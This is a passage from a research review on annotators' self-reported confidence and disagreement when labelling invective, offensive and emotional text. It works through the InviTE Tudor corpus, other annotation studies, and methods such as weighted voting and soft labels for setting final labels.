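The first round also found only 182 invectives in the 1,443 random sentences, too few to train a classifier. Spliethoff and colleagues then searched the books for likely words and added 532 sentences by hand. Some search terms were among the most hateful words in their earlier study, and others were frequent words they considered potentially invective. The list includes "papist", "harlot", "idolat", "wicked" and "fornicat", with any ending allowed. It also includes innocuous words such as "agaynst", and the stem "sin", which matches "since" and "sing".

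If the labels of the random sentences did not change, 378 of the 532 added sentences (71%) are invective, compared with 12.6% of the random ones. Spliethoff and colleagues warn that the corpus can no longer show how common invective was in different decades or among different groups of authors. The same caution applies to the targets, because many of the search terms are religious and the search must account for part of the large share of religious invective.

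Keyword searches also favour the insults that researchers already know. The list has no entry for foxes or wolves, although the team's papers present both as typical insults of the period. In 1592, the Protestant writer Andrew Willet described his opponents as "the foxes that destroy the lords vineyard". Unless the team standardised spelling before searching, a search for "heretic" would also miss "heretikes", and one for "hypocrite" would miss "hipocrites". Both spellings are among the ten hateful terms a historian picked out for the earlier study.

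### Agreement at each level

The two annotators agreed on whether 1,456 of the 1,675 sentences were invective. Agreement was lower on the type of invective and lowest on the target. Spliethoff and colleagues point out that these scores depend on one another, because "non-invective" is also a label for type and target. Two annotators who disagree about whether a sentence is invective therefore also disagree about its type and target, so the scores for those two cannot be higher than the score for invective.

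Some arithmetic removes most of this dependence. Raw agreement of 87% and a kappa of 0.53 imply that the annotators would have agreed on about 72% of the sentences by chance. With 219 disputes, this level of chance agreement is possible only if both annotators marked the same 155 to 175 sentences as invective. The last column of the table estimates how often they chose the same type or target for those sentences.

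| Question | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Agreement where both saw invective (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invective or not | 87% | 0.53 | |
| Type | 85% | 0.48 | about four in five |
| Target | 82% | 0.39 | about half |

By these estimates, the annotators were fairly good at telling literal from metaphorical insults, and the low kappa for type mostly reflects their disagreements about what was invective. Agreement on the target was weak. When both annotators saw an insult, they gave it the same target only about half the time, and choosing at random in proportion to the frequency of the five targets would already produce about 22% agreement. The raw figure of 82% is much higher because most sentences contain no invective.

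Agreement was also low on the yes-or-no question of whether a sentence was invective. When one annotator marked a sentence as invective, the other did so in about 60% of cases. Although two specialists applied detailed guidelines, the kappa of 0.53 is below the 0.66 that Krippendorff considers the minimum for tentative conclusions. Crowdworkers with prescriptive guidelines in the Röttger experiment reached 0.78 on modern posts. The age of the texts may explain part of the difference, since even trained historians have trouble recognising irony and humour in texts this old.

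The same arithmetic shows that at least one annotator marked fewer than 400 of the 1,675 shared sentences as invective. The corpus contains 560 invectives, so unless the team later overruled both annotators on some sentences, more than 160 of them, over a quarter, must come from the 300 sentences that only one person labelled.

### Disputes between two confident people

In their earlier study, Hoeken and colleagues asked two historians to rate a word in a given sentence as not, weakly or strongly hateful, or to choose "Cannot decide". One historian chose "Cannot decide" at least once in 88 of 1,000 sentence pairs and the other in 15 of 500. Hoeken and colleagues left these cases out when they calculated agreement, but kappa was still only 0.315. Of the 50 words that both historians rated, one found seven hateful, while the other, who rarely declined to answer, found 35.

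For InviTE, annotators had to answer yes or no for every sentence and separately mark the answer "confident" or "less confident". This keeps every sentence in the agreement score, and the doubtful ones still have a label that shows which way the annotator leaned. The marks covered only the yes-or-no question, so annotators could not record doubt about the target, where agreement was worst.

Spliethoff and colleagues report that average confidence was 97% on sentences where the annotators agreed and 87% where they disagreed. They conclude that disagreement goes with lower certainty and that this validates the confidence measure. They don't explain how they calculated the averages, but since there were only two possible marks, each average is most likely the percentage of marks that were "confident". If so, one can work out how many disputes involved any doubt.

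Two annotators each gave one confidence mark to each of the 219 disputed sentences, making 438 marks. If 87% were "confident", about 57 were "less confident". Between about 29 and 57 disputes therefore involved some doubt, depending on how often both annotators were unsure about the same sentence. In at least about 162 disputes, neither annotator was unsure.

| | Agreed | Disputed |
|---|---|---|
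| Sentences | 1,456 | 219 |
| Confidence marks, two per sentence | 2,912 | 438 |
| Share of marks that were "confident" | 97% | 87% |
| Number of "less confident" marks | about 87 | about 57 |
| Sentences where both annotators were confident | 1,369 to 1,412 | 162 to 190 |

At least 74% of the disputes therefore arose between two people who were both sure of their answer. A sentence with at least one doubtful mark was still more likely to be disputed, with a chance of about 40%, compared with 11% or 12% for a sentence without one. But if the team had used the marks to decide which sentences needed a second reader, they would have found at most about a quarter of the 219 disputes that labelling the sentences twice uncovered.

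Two confident annotators may disagree because they have different thresholds for what disparages someone, or because one of them unknowingly lacks a piece of knowledge, such as the meaning of the wolf. Merten, Wever and colleagues (2021), in *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change*, discuss a related problem in the grammatical labelling of medieval and early modern German. They distinguish doubt caused by a text with two valid readings from doubt caused by an annotator's lack of knowledge, and note that well-known annotation software does not let annotators record which kind they have.

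A single "less confident" mark covers both kinds of doubt, although an expert can resolve only one of them, a lack of knowledge, by looking something up. Merten and colleagues would rather have annotators list every label they consider plausible, preferring vague but correct information to a precise label that is wrong. On a yes-or-no question, listing both answers would only mean "I don't know", so InviTE's combination of an answer and a confidence mark keeps more information there. A list would have been useful for the five targets.

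### What happened to the disputed sentences

Every sentence in the corpus has one final label, but Spliethoff and colleagues do not say how they settled the 219 disputes. The annotators may have discussed them, or the label of the person who read the whole corpus may have prevailed. The choice could matter a good deal, even though the disputes are only 11% of the corpus. Settling them all as invective would give 219 more invective sentences than settling them all as non-invective, and the corpus has just 560 invective sentences.

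It is also unclear how two confidence marks became one. The experts disagreed on 219 sentences, but the final corpus marks only 115 as "less confident", so at least 104 disputed sentences are marked "confident". Anyone who uses the mark to select safe labels will unknowingly include these. A field recording whether the two annotators agreed would be more useful for this, and the team had the information to add one for 1,675 sentences.

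### Model errors on doubtful sentences

Spliethoff and colleagues also checked whether models made more mistakes on the sentences the annotators had been unsure about. They trained three models of the BERT family on 80% of the corpus at a time and tested them on a different 10%, rotating the parts until each model had been tested on every sentence once. MacBERTh had already been trained on historical English, and the other two on modern text. Two general-purpose language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, received only a short instruction. Both are small models from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

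| Model | Errors on 1,860 confident sentences | Errors on 115 less confident sentences |
|---|---|---|
| MacBERTh | 139 (7.5%) | 41 (35.7%) |
| BERT | 230 (12.4%) | 41 (35.7%) |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 231 (12.4%) | 49 (42.6%) |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 315 (16.9%) | 39 (33.9%) |
| Qwen2 (7B) | 509 (27.4%) | 65 (56.5%) |

All five models did much worse on the sentences labelled with less confidence, where MacBERTh's error rate was nearly five times as high. The mixture of classes cannot explain this. MacBERTh got 17.1% of all invective sentences wrong and 5.9% of the others, so even a set made up entirely of invectives should have produced about 20 errors, but it made 41. Spliethoff and colleagues infer that the errors come from the difficulty of the sentences rather than from flaws in the models.

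Another explanation is that some of the labels are wrong. An annotator who is unsure will choose the wrong answer more often, and a model that gives the right one is then marked wrong. The comparison between MacBERTh and Llama is consistent with this. On the confident sentences, MacBERTh made fewer than half as many errors as Llama, having learned from some 1,500 of these annotators' labels. On the less confident ones, it made two more errors than Llama. This would be expected if the doubtful labels followed no pattern that a model could learn, either because the sentences are ambiguous or because the labels are partly arbitrary. With 115 sentences, though, a real advantage of a few points could easily go undetected.

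The marks also account for only a minority of the errors, since 139 of MacBERTh's 180 mistakes were on sentences marked "confident". Some of these mistakes must be failures of the model, but the two experts had disagreed on at least 104 of the "confident" sentences. Spliethoff and colleagues do not report how many of the mistakes were on those sentences. If many were, MacBERTh may often have given the same answer as the annotator whose label was not kept.

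## Do annotators know when others will disagree with them?

When the two InviTE annotators disagreed, both usually felt sure of their answers. In studies with more annotators, groups do tend to feel less sure about the texts that divide them, but how well an individual's confidence predicts disagreement varies greatly. Most of these studies concern other subjective tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence is emotional.

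### Three kinds of doubt

Self-reported confidence is an annotator's statement of how sure they are of a label. Annotators give it by ticking a box, choosing a point on a short scale or entering a number between 0 and 1, usually straight after choosing the label.

Suppose an annotator marks the post "Send them back" as hate speech but adds that she is not sure. She may doubt what the text means because she can't tell whether "them" refers to migrants or faulty goods, and more context would settle that. She may know that it refers to migrants but doubt whether the project's definition covers demands for deportation, and a clearer guideline would settle that. Or she may have no doubt about her own answer and be predicting that other people will see the post differently.

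The usual question, "How confident are you about your answer?", does not separate doubt about one's own answer from the expectation that others will disagree. It is especially puzzling in descriptive projects, because people who report their own reactions can hardly be wrong about them. In *Emotion Ratings*, Troiano, Padó and Klinger (2021) asked three raters for their immediate, personal impression of whether a sentence was emotional, and then asked how confident they were. Troiano et al. interpret low confidence as a sign that people expect to differ from others, but their question did not mention other people.

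Some projects record annotators' uncertainty separately from their disagreement with the definition. In *Antisemitic Messages?* (Jikeli, Karali and colleagues, 2023), eight trained annotators labelled tweets as "confident antisemitic", "probably antisemitic", "probably not antisemitic", "confident not antisemitic" or "don't know". Anyone who chose one of the antisemitic labels also had to name the section of the official definition that applied. Annotators could tick a box if they personally disagreed with how a tweet was classified under the definition, so they did not have to express that objection as uncertainty.

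Projects can also ask annotators to predict how others would label a text, a method called vicarious annotation. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) studies it as a way of analysing disagreement, and *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) applies it to offence in American politics. These predictions can be systematically wrong. *Whose Judgments Count?* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Solomon, Hall and colleagues subtitled "Partisans agree on what hate speech to censor but do not know it".

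Published datasets also use "confidence" to mean agreement among annotators. *MISO-BR* (2026), a corpus of misogyny in Brazilian Portuguese, has a "confidence_label" field that records whether the three annotators were unanimous or split two to one. They split over "Que mulher besta!!" (roughly, "What a silly woman!!"), and the field would have the same value even if each of them had been completely sure of their own label.

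### Do people feel less sure about divisive texts?

In *Modeling Ambiguity with Many Annotators and Self-Assessments of Annotator Certainty*, Andresen, Vauth and Zinsmeister (2020) had annotators judge whether sentences were about illness. As with offence, everyone has a rough idea of what illness is, but people draw the line in different places. The study used 960 German sentences, half from dystopian novels and half from parliamentary speeches, and collected 30 judgements on each from a pool of 77 crowdworkers and students. The guidelines offered little more than three example sentences. After each yes or no answer, annotators rated themselves very certain, rather certain, rather uncertain or very uncertain.

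Annotators seldom had doubts. Of the 28,800 answers, 81.9% were "very certain", 16.5% were "rather certain", and less than 2% were in the two uncertain categories combined. For each sentence, Andresen and colleagues compared the share of annotators who gave the more popular answer with the share who felt very certain. The two shares had a correlation of 0.68, so annotators tended to be less certain about the sentences they disagreed on.

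Easy sentences raise this correlation. All 30 annotators gave the same answer on 552 of the 960 sentences, many of which had nothing to do with illness. Without these unanimous sentences, the correlation falls to 0.57, so certainty accounts for about a third of the variation in agreement. Annotators were also often unsure of answers that everyone else shared. All of them felt very certain on only 118 sentences, so at least 434 of the unanimous sentences left at least one annotator less than very certain.

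Annotators disagreed most about sentences containing words such as "paranoia", "madness", "addiction" and "cough", and hardly at all about those containing "malaria" or "leukaemia". People know what a cough is but disagree about whether it counts as an illness, so an annotator with a settled view can feel certain and still be in the minority.

Two studies on other tasks found weaker links. In *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) asked five annotators whether a statement followed from a caption and how confident they were on a scale from 1 to 6. Average confidence fell from 5.39 when all five agreed to 4.94 when one dissented and 4.67 when they split three to two, which is still well above the middle of the scale. They conclude that disagreement can reflect competing interpretations that people hold with confidence.

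In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated how subjective texts were on a scale from 0 to 100 and marked each rating as not at all, partially or entirely certain. Their combined confidence was almost unrelated to the size of their disagreements, with a correlation of −0.09 that could easily be due to chance. Four months later, two of them rated 250 texts again, mostly ones that had divided the group, and agreed much better. One suspected that, after several subjective texts in a row, she had started looking for signs of objectivity, which would have given her no reason to feel unsure at the time.

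People can also be certain because they see only one of two possible readings. Andresen and colleagues describe an experiment by Poesio and Artstein in which 18 students marked what the pronouns and similar expressions in a dialogue referred to, and could choose several answers if they noticed an ambiguity. Some ambiguities emerged only when the researchers compared answers, because no single student had noticed them. Toxic comments may work similarly. When the annotators of *ToxiREX* reviewed their disagreements, they usually accepted that the other person's reading was valid, except where someone had made a plain error. A confidence rating given before the review could not have reflected a reading they had not yet seen.

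### What one annotator's certainty is worth

The correlation of 0.68 was calculated across sentences, each averaged over 30 people, so it is weak evidence about any one annotator. Suppose that 15 of the 30 always choose "very certain", and the other 15 do so only when a sentence is clear. All 30 will then be very certain about a clear sentence, but only 15 about an ambiguous one. If the ambiguous sentences also divide the group, the correlation across sentences will be almost perfect, although half of the annotators' ratings are uninformative. The annotators who feel unsure may also not be the ones who disagree with the majority. When 24 annotators say yes and six say no, all the unsure ones could be among the 24.

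Andresen and colleagues found that annotators used the certainty scale very differently, and called these habits "certainty profiles". The average annotator chose "very certain" 78% of the time, but eight always chose it and one never did. The ratings from those eight can't help predict which sentences others will label differently, because they are the same for every sentence.

In 362 cases, only about 1.5% of the "very certain" answers, an annotator was very certain but voted against the majority. Of the 77 annotators, 55 did this at least once, and 17 were at least once very certain when everybody else gave the opposite answer. On average, 91% of annotators sided with the majority for the novels and 96% for the speeches, which implies that some 1,900 answers went against the majority. If the 362 cases include all the very certain ones, about 1,500 must have come from the 5,200 less certain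 answers, a rate of almost 30%.

By this estimate, annotators' doubt was a useful warning of disagreement across the whole pool. It worked better than in the Tudor corpus, perhaps partly because of the confidence scale. An annotator who chose "rather certain" here would probably have ticked "confident" there, where the only alternative was "less confident".

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) examined whether more confident annotators agree more with others. Seventeen students looked for psychological manipulation, a form of verbal abuse, in film dialogues and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, with three students judging each dialogue. Students with higher average confidence did not agree more with the others, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.21, p = 0.41). Seventeen people are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a strong positive one is unlikely. The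 researchers noticed that some students habitually chose 4 or 5, while many gave a 2 or 3 whenever they were not entirely certain. The students also had different thresholds for manipulation, and strict and lenient annotators can be equally sure of their standards.

*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025), which reviews research on annotators in general, reports that confidence ratings are usually reliable, but that unskilled annotators overestimate themselves and very skilled experts underestimate how they compare with their peers. This is hard to apply to offensive language, where there may be no correct answer to measure skill against, but it suggests that a project should not give more weight to an annotator simply because she sounds more confident than the others.

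### Confidence and intensity

People may also feel sure that a text is emotional, or offensive, simply because the emotion or the insult is strong. Troiano and colleagues examined this with 700 English sentences, 100 from each of seven genres, including blogs, news, fiction and television. Three master's students with some experience in emotion analysis labelled each sentence emotional or neutral and rated their confidence from 1 to 3. If they chose "emotional", they also rated the intensity of the emotion from 1 to 3.

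Agreement was low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.34. All three raters chose "emotional" for 304 sentences and "neutral" for 88, and they disagreed on the other 308. Their thresholds differed a great deal, as the published counts imply that the first rater found 336 sentences emotional, the second 489 and the third 565.

Raters who called a sentence emotional were less confident when others disagreed with them. When two raters disagreed about a sentence, the one who called it emotional had chosen the highest confidence in only 55 of 616 cases, or 9%. The counts also imply that about 45% of the "emotional" labels had the highest confidence when the raters were unanimous, but at most 12% when they were divided. Troiano and colleagues give no such breakdown for the "neutral" labels, so it is unclear whether the raters who chose "neutral" had doubts too.

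Raters tended to be more confident when they rated an emotion as more intense. On the 304 sentences that all three found emotional, the correlations between confidence and intensity were 0.50, 0.58 and 0.64 for the individual raters. No one combined the highest intensity with the lowest confidence, but all three were fully sure that "I bruised my lip" was emotional while giving it the lowest intensity. The illness experiment had a similar pattern. Annotators were very certain 83% of the time when they thought illness was the central topic of a sentence, but only 58% of the time when they thought it was marginal.

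Troiano and colleagues ask whether people confuse intensity with confidence, and whether systems trained to predict intensity are predicting confidence instead. They suggest that guidelines should tell raters to keep the two apart. The same problem could easily arise with offence. If an annotator is sure about a vicious slur and unsure about a mild jibe, her confidence rating is partly a second rating of how offensive the text is. A low rating would still help to identify posts close to her threshold for offensiveness, but it would be wrong to treat it as a sign that she had misunderstood the post or worked carelessly.

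### Agreement by emptying a category

Because the doubtful "emotional" labels were often disputed, Troiano and colleagues tested the effect of treating them as neutral. They did the same with labels of low intensity. The table gives the number of sentences on which all three raters then agreed. Kappa for the two milder thresholds is calculated from these counts, and the other values are as published.

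| "Emotional" labels that still count | All agree: emotional | All agree: neutral | All agree: total | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 304 | 88 | 392 | 0.34 |
| Confidence 2 or 3 | 187 | 172 | 359 | 0.35 |
| Confidence 3 only | 56 | 430 | 486 | 0.39 |
| Intensity 2 or 3 | 82 | 335 | 417 | 0.37 |
| Intensity 3 only | 7 | 619 | 626 | 0.30 |

Keeping only the fully confident labels raised the number of unanimous sentences from 392 to 486, but kappa rose only from 0.34 to 0.39. The number of sentences that everyone found emotional fell from 304 to 56, while the number that everyone found neutral rose from 88 to 430. Agreement increased largely because the procedure left few sentences in the category that the raters disagreed about.

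In the extreme case in the bottom row, with only the most intense labels left, the three raters agreed on 626 of the 700 sentences (almost 90%), but only seven of these were emotional, and kappa was lower than at the start. The milder confidence threshold reduced the number of unanimous sentences to 359, because it broke up some unanimous "emotional" labels without creating enough unanimous "neutral" ones to replace them.

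The threshold also changes labels that nobody disputed. All three raters called "We didn't get to bury the others" emotional, each with a confidence of 2. The strict threshold changes all three labels to neutral, so the raters appear to agree on a label that none of them chose. A doubtful "neutral", however, stays neutral. A project that counted a post as offensive only when the annotators were fully sure would relabel milder insults as not offensive in the same way, and its agreement score might well improve.

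Troiano and colleagues acknowledge that such filtering may be too restrictive. Their results do support a more modest use of confidence: examining doubtful labels during a pilot phase to see whether annotators' doubts follow a pattern that better guidelines could address.

### The evidence on offensive language

Few studies have collected annotators' confidence in their labels for hateful or toxic texts, and even fewer have compared it with disagreement. The InviTE corpus is the main recent example. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) includes a confidence score between 0 and 1 for every label (0.82 on average), but it labels the sentiment of comments on an uprising in Bangladesh, and the scores are mainly for filtering the data.

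*Annotating Antisemitic Online Content. Towards an Applicable Definition of Antisemitism* (Jikeli, Cavar and Miehling, 2019) describes an early version of a project in which two annotators labelled 172 tweets containing "Jew" or a word beginning with it, and another two labelled 247 tweets containing "Israel". All four had studied antisemitism and had a detailed definition, but in 60 of the 106 cases where they applied the label "antisemitic", they chose "probably" rather than "confident". In the illness experiment, people with hardly any guidelines were less than very certain only 18% of the time. Perhaps knowing more about a subject makes people see more ways of being wrong, although the tweets may simply have been harder to label.

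Some doubts came from a lack of knowledge. One annotator chose "probably antisemitic" more often than her partner, partly because she was less familiar with organisations that document antisemitism. She labelled a tweet by one of these organisations as antisemitic, while her partner was confident that it was not. Jikeli and colleagues agree with the partner.

In another case, the more hesitant annotator seems to have been right. After a school shooting in Florida, a user asked why nobody talked about the gunman's swastika and his hatred of Jews, and another replied that the school had many Jewish pupils. One annotator called the reply antisemitic because it could hint that Jews were suppressing the story. The other, who had noticed the writer's odd profile name, chose "probably not antisemitic". The writer's other posts criticised bigotry, and Jikeli and colleagues decided that the writer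 was most likely pointing out that the attack had been racist.

The 2023 dataset grew to 6,941 tweets, with two annotators for each. Their kappa was 0.66 before discussion, which settled nearly all of their disagreements. The published dataset labels tweets only as "antisemitic" or "not antisemitic" and counts "don't know" as the latter, so users cannot see which tweets the annotators were unsure about. Jikeli and colleagues do not report whether "probably" labels led to more disputes than "confident" ones, although their annotation form recorded the data needed to check this.

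Doubt does not necessarily make an annotator inconsistent. For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of toxic comments in French, the main annotator labelled 500 comments twice and gave the same answer 97–98% of the time, despite marking nearly 10% of them "maybe". A second annotator disagreed with the first on about 10% of the comments. The similar percentages might mean that the two disagreed mostly on the "maybe" comments, but the published figures do not show whether they did.

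Clearer rules should remove doubt about the rules themselves, and Hou (2024), in *Mitigating Biases to Embrace Diversity*, offers a first hint that they also make annotators feel surer. Hou had two graduate students decide, without further instructions, whether 400 tweets were toxic or offensive. Two others labelled the same tweets after five hours of training, using detailed criteria that required them to decide whether the language was directed at someone else and add up points for aggressive words and constructions. All four then rated their confidence in their work as a whole from 1 to 5.

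| | Without criteria | With criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the two annotators | 2 and 3 | 4.5 and 4 |
| Raw agreement | 76.5% | 92.5% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.52 | 0.75 |

The students with criteria were surer and agreed more, but four people are too few to show much about confidence. Even if the criteria made no difference, random allocation would put the two surest students in the criteria group one time in six. Hou did not allocate the students at random, though. Both students with criteria were linguists, while one of the other two studied marketing and said that many tweets in African American English were hard to understand. One of the linguists had studied that dialect before, which would have helped with or without criteria. Each student also gave only one confidence rating for the whole job, so we cannot tell whether anyone felt less sure about the tweets on which the pair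 disagreed.

The students' comments are more useful than their scores because they show what the doubts were about. The marketing student had trouble with the text and was still confused about many of the tweets a month later. One of the students with criteria was unsure how to apply a rule, since a tweet with several sentences could be directed at more than one target. The other said it didn't really matter how a writer used a phrase, because the guide counted it as aggressive if some people saw it that way. That student's rating of 4 may therefore express confidence in having followed the guide rather than in whether the tweets were offensive.

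## How can confidence ratings be used to set the final label?

Suppose three annotators read the post "Our mayor is a clueless old fool". Two label it offensive but aren't very sure, and the third is certain it isn't. A majority vote ignores these confidence ratings and makes "offensive" the gold label. To use the ratings, a project can drop the doubtful labels, send the post to an adjudicator, give the certain annotator's vote more weight, or combine the three answers into a soft label. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on tasks that they assume have a correct answer, such as sorting claims by topic, so the results may not apply to labelling offensive language.

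### Dropping doubtful labels

If the project drops every low-confidence label, only "not offensive" remains, and one of the three annotators decides the gold label. Unlike the threshold test by Troiano and colleagues, dropping a doubtful label at least doesn't turn it into its opposite.

Song, Petrak and colleagues (2020) used confidence ratings to help clean up the labels in *Classification Aware Neural Topic Model for COVID-19 Disinformation Categorisation*. At an online hackathon, 27 volunteers sorted false claims about covid-19 into ten topics and rated their confidence from 0 to 9. Kappa was only 0.47 on the claims that more than one volunteer had labelled. The team then checked how agreement changed without each volunteer and removed the two who did worst on this check. It also discarded labels below a confidence threshold, set separately for each volunteer and usually at 6. Kappa rose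 to 0.70, and the collection shrank from 1,480 to 1,293 claims.

Some of that rise in kappa was guaranteed, because the team chose whom to remove by looking at agreement. The two kappas were also calculated on different sets of claims, since the number of claims with more than one label fell from 424 to 255. Of the remaining claims, 80% had only one label, so agreement on them could not be checked. Separate thresholds for each annotator were still a good idea, because a rating of 6 is low for someone who usually gives 9 and high for someone who usually gives 4.

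Dropping doubtful items from a test set makes the test easier. In the Tudor corpus, the best model misclassified 9.1% of all sentences but only 7.5% of those marked "confident". The second figure alone would lead readers to overestimate how well the model performs on ordinary text, which includes borderline cases.

### Sending doubtful posts to an adjudicator

A project that can't afford to label every post twice could have an adjudicator check only the posts the annotator was unsure about. This works if annotators are unsure about the posts that others would label differently. In the Tudor corpus, these checks would have found at most a quarter of the disagreements.

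The figures from *ToxiFrench* are more encouraging. A second annotator rated 500 French comments, half of which the main annotator considered toxic, as "yes", "maybe yes", "maybe no" or "no". The published percentages imply that the two annotators disagreed on about 48 comments, and that the second answered "maybe" on about 38 of these. An adjudicator who read only the 95 or so "maybe" comments would have found almost 80% of the disagreements. When the second annotator gave a definite answer, the two disagreed less than 3% of the time.

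The second annotator of the French comments chose "maybe" for 19% of them and the main annotator for 8.6%, so the number of comments sent to the adjudicator would have depended on whose ratings the project used. The Tudor annotators marked only about 4% of their answers "less confident", too few to identify many disputes.

An adjudicator can supply knowledge that an annotator lacks. But if two annotators understand the post about the mayor and are unsure whether it is bad enough to count as offensive, the adjudicator can only apply a rule already in the guidelines or add a fourth opinion. A descriptive project doesn't need adjudication, because it aims to record annotators' differing judgements.

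### Weighting the votes

Weighted voting means assigning a number to each confidence level and adding up the numbers for each label. If high confidence counts as 1 and low confidence as 0.4, two low-confidence votes for "offensive" total 0.8 and lose to one high-confidence vote for "not offensive". If low confidence counts as 0.6, they total 1.2 and win. Dividing the "offensive" total by the combined total for both labels gives a simple soft label.

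| Value of a low-confidence vote | Votes for "offensive" | Votes for "not offensive" | Gold label | Soft label: share offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (ratings ignored) | 2.0 | 1.0 | Offensive | 67% |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Offensive | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Tie | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Not offensive | 44% |

The annotators gave the same answers in every row, and only the researcher's choice of number changed. Nothing about the post makes 0.4 more accurate than 0.6.

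For a task with correct answers, the weights need not be arbitrary. If annotators make their mistakes independently and both labels are equally likely, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Suppose doubtful answers are right 60% of the time and confident ones 90%. The weights are then 0.41 and 2.20, so one confident annotator outvotes five doubtful ones. If confident answers are right only 65% of the time, their weight is 0.62 and the two doubtful annotators outvote the confident one. A project can measure these rates with test questions whose answers it knows. To measure them on posts like the one about the mayor, it would first have to decide whether each post is offensive, which is what the vote was supposed to settle. Using the majority's view as the correct answer would count every minority opinion as a mistake.

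Weighting votes by confidence also favours annotators who sound sure. An annotator who always chooses the highest confidence, as eight of the 77 did in the illness experiment, would outvote more hesitant colleagues whenever they disagreed. *EM-Based Inference of True Labels Using Confidence Judgments* (Oyama, Baba and colleagues, 2013) addresses this by estimating how well each worker judges their own accuracy. It builds on the Dawid-Skene model, a statistical method that estimates the true labels and each worker's error rates together, so that someone who is often sure and often wrong loses influence. In its experiments with crowdsourced data, using confidence ratings this way could make the inferred labels more accurate.

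*Combining Self-reported Confidences from Uncertain Annotators to Improve Label Quality* (Sandrock, Herde and colleagues, 2019) also assumes honest annotators with different levels of expertise who contradict one another. It distinguishes between confidence as people express it, probabilities produced by machines such as robots, and scores that are not on a normalised scale. It proposes two strategies for fusing several annotators' confidences into one. In its evaluation, this approach did better than a maximum likelihood estimate and a confidence-weighted majority vote (the method in the table above). Simply adding up ratings is therefore probably not the best way to use them, even for tasks with correct answers.

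Neither method solves the problem for offence, because both treat contradictions as a result of limited knowledge or skill. An annotator who belongs to the insulted group and often sees offence where others don't could therefore look unreliable. That may be acceptable in a prescriptive project, if the annotator is misapplying the rules, but not in a descriptive one.

### From ratings to soft labels

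A soft label of 44% offensive avoids choosing a single class. In theory, it also gives a system more to learn from. De Vries and Thierens (2024) point out in *Learning with Confidence* that one example labelled 75% one class and 25% the other carries about as much information as four identical examples with hard labels, three of one class and one of the other. In their simulations, accurate soft labels helped most when there was little data and one class was rare, as is usual with offensive language. When they added random errors to the soft labels but kept the hard labels perfect, soft labels still did better on very small samples, but hard labels did better from about 50 examples. On real hospital data with experts' confidence scores, systems trained on soft labels predicted the recorded diagnosis no better than those trained on hard labels, but they estimated confidence more accurately.

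Asking annotators directly for probabilities is one way to get soft labels from a few people. Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) did this with six annotators per image in *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*. In *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023), Wu, Li and colleagues applied the idea to text with even fewer annotators. They used two datasets. One was the collection of covid-19 claims by Song and colleagues, before the clean-up. The other, VaxxHesitancy, contains 3,221 tweets labelled as for vaccination, against it, hesitant or irrelevant, with confidence rated from 1 to 5. For tweets with a confidence below 4, Wu and colleagues asked new annotators for an optional second choice and collected 569 second choices.

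Their method first converts the ratings to numbers between 0.6 and 1, and then adjusts each annotator's number in two steps. If *c* is the converted confidence and *C* the number of categories, the first step gives

*p* = *c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)(*C* − 1))

With two categories, *p* is simply *c*. With ten, a confidence of 0.6 shrinks to 0.14, because the formula assumes that any one of ten labels is unlikely to be right before anyone has voted for it. The second step brings in the annotator's record:

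*q* = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *h* is how often the annotator gives a label when a colleague has also given it, and *f* is how often the annotator gives it when no colleague has. The method assigns *q* to the annotator's first choice and the rest to the second choice. If there is no second choice, it spreads the rest evenly over the other categories. The final soft label is the average over the annotators.

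Two annotators might both call the post about the mayor offensive with a confidence of 0.6. The first gives that label to 80% of the posts that other annotators find offensive and 10% of the rest, so *q* is 0.92. The second gives it to 90% and 45%, so *q* is 0.75. The adjustment therefore gives less weight to annotators who often find posts offensive when others do not. It also assumes that annotators who agree with the others are reliable, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it would give misleading results if poor annotators agreed with one another.

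They trained a BERT model on each kind of label and measured its F1 score, averaged over the categories, and its calibration error. Calibration error is the typical gap between how sure a model is and how often it is right, so lower is better.

| Labels used for training | Vaccine tweets: F1 | Vaccine tweets: calibration error | Covid claims: F1 | Covid claims: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
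| Majority vote, ties settled at random | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Hard label chosen with the help of confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| Soft label without confidence | 71.0 | 0.171 | 68.2 | 0.160 |
| Soft label with confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |
| The same plus second choices | 74.5 | 0.106 | – | – |
| The same plus the adjustment for agreement | 75.2 | 0.099 | 70.4 | 0.118 |

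The full method improved F1 on the vaccine tweets by five points and cut the calibration error by more than half. But almost three of the five points came from using confidence to choose an ordinary hard label. At least three quarters of the training tweets had only one annotator, so for these there was no vote to weight, and part of the gain may come from no longer settling ties at random. Soft labels affected calibration more than accuracy. On the covid claims, the adjustment for agreement made both scores worse, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the many categories and the small number of claims labelled by the same people. The first formula may also have contributed, because it greatly shrinks confidence when there are ten categories.

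Scores varied a lot between the five rounds of testing, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. Converting the lowest rating on the covid claims to 0.1 instead of 0.6 lowered F1 by 0.5 points, or by 1.2 when the training data contained only claims that the annotators had been sure about. Wu and colleagues tried several conversion scales and kept the one with the best results. They compared the scales on the same data they used for testing, so the published gains are probably a little too high.

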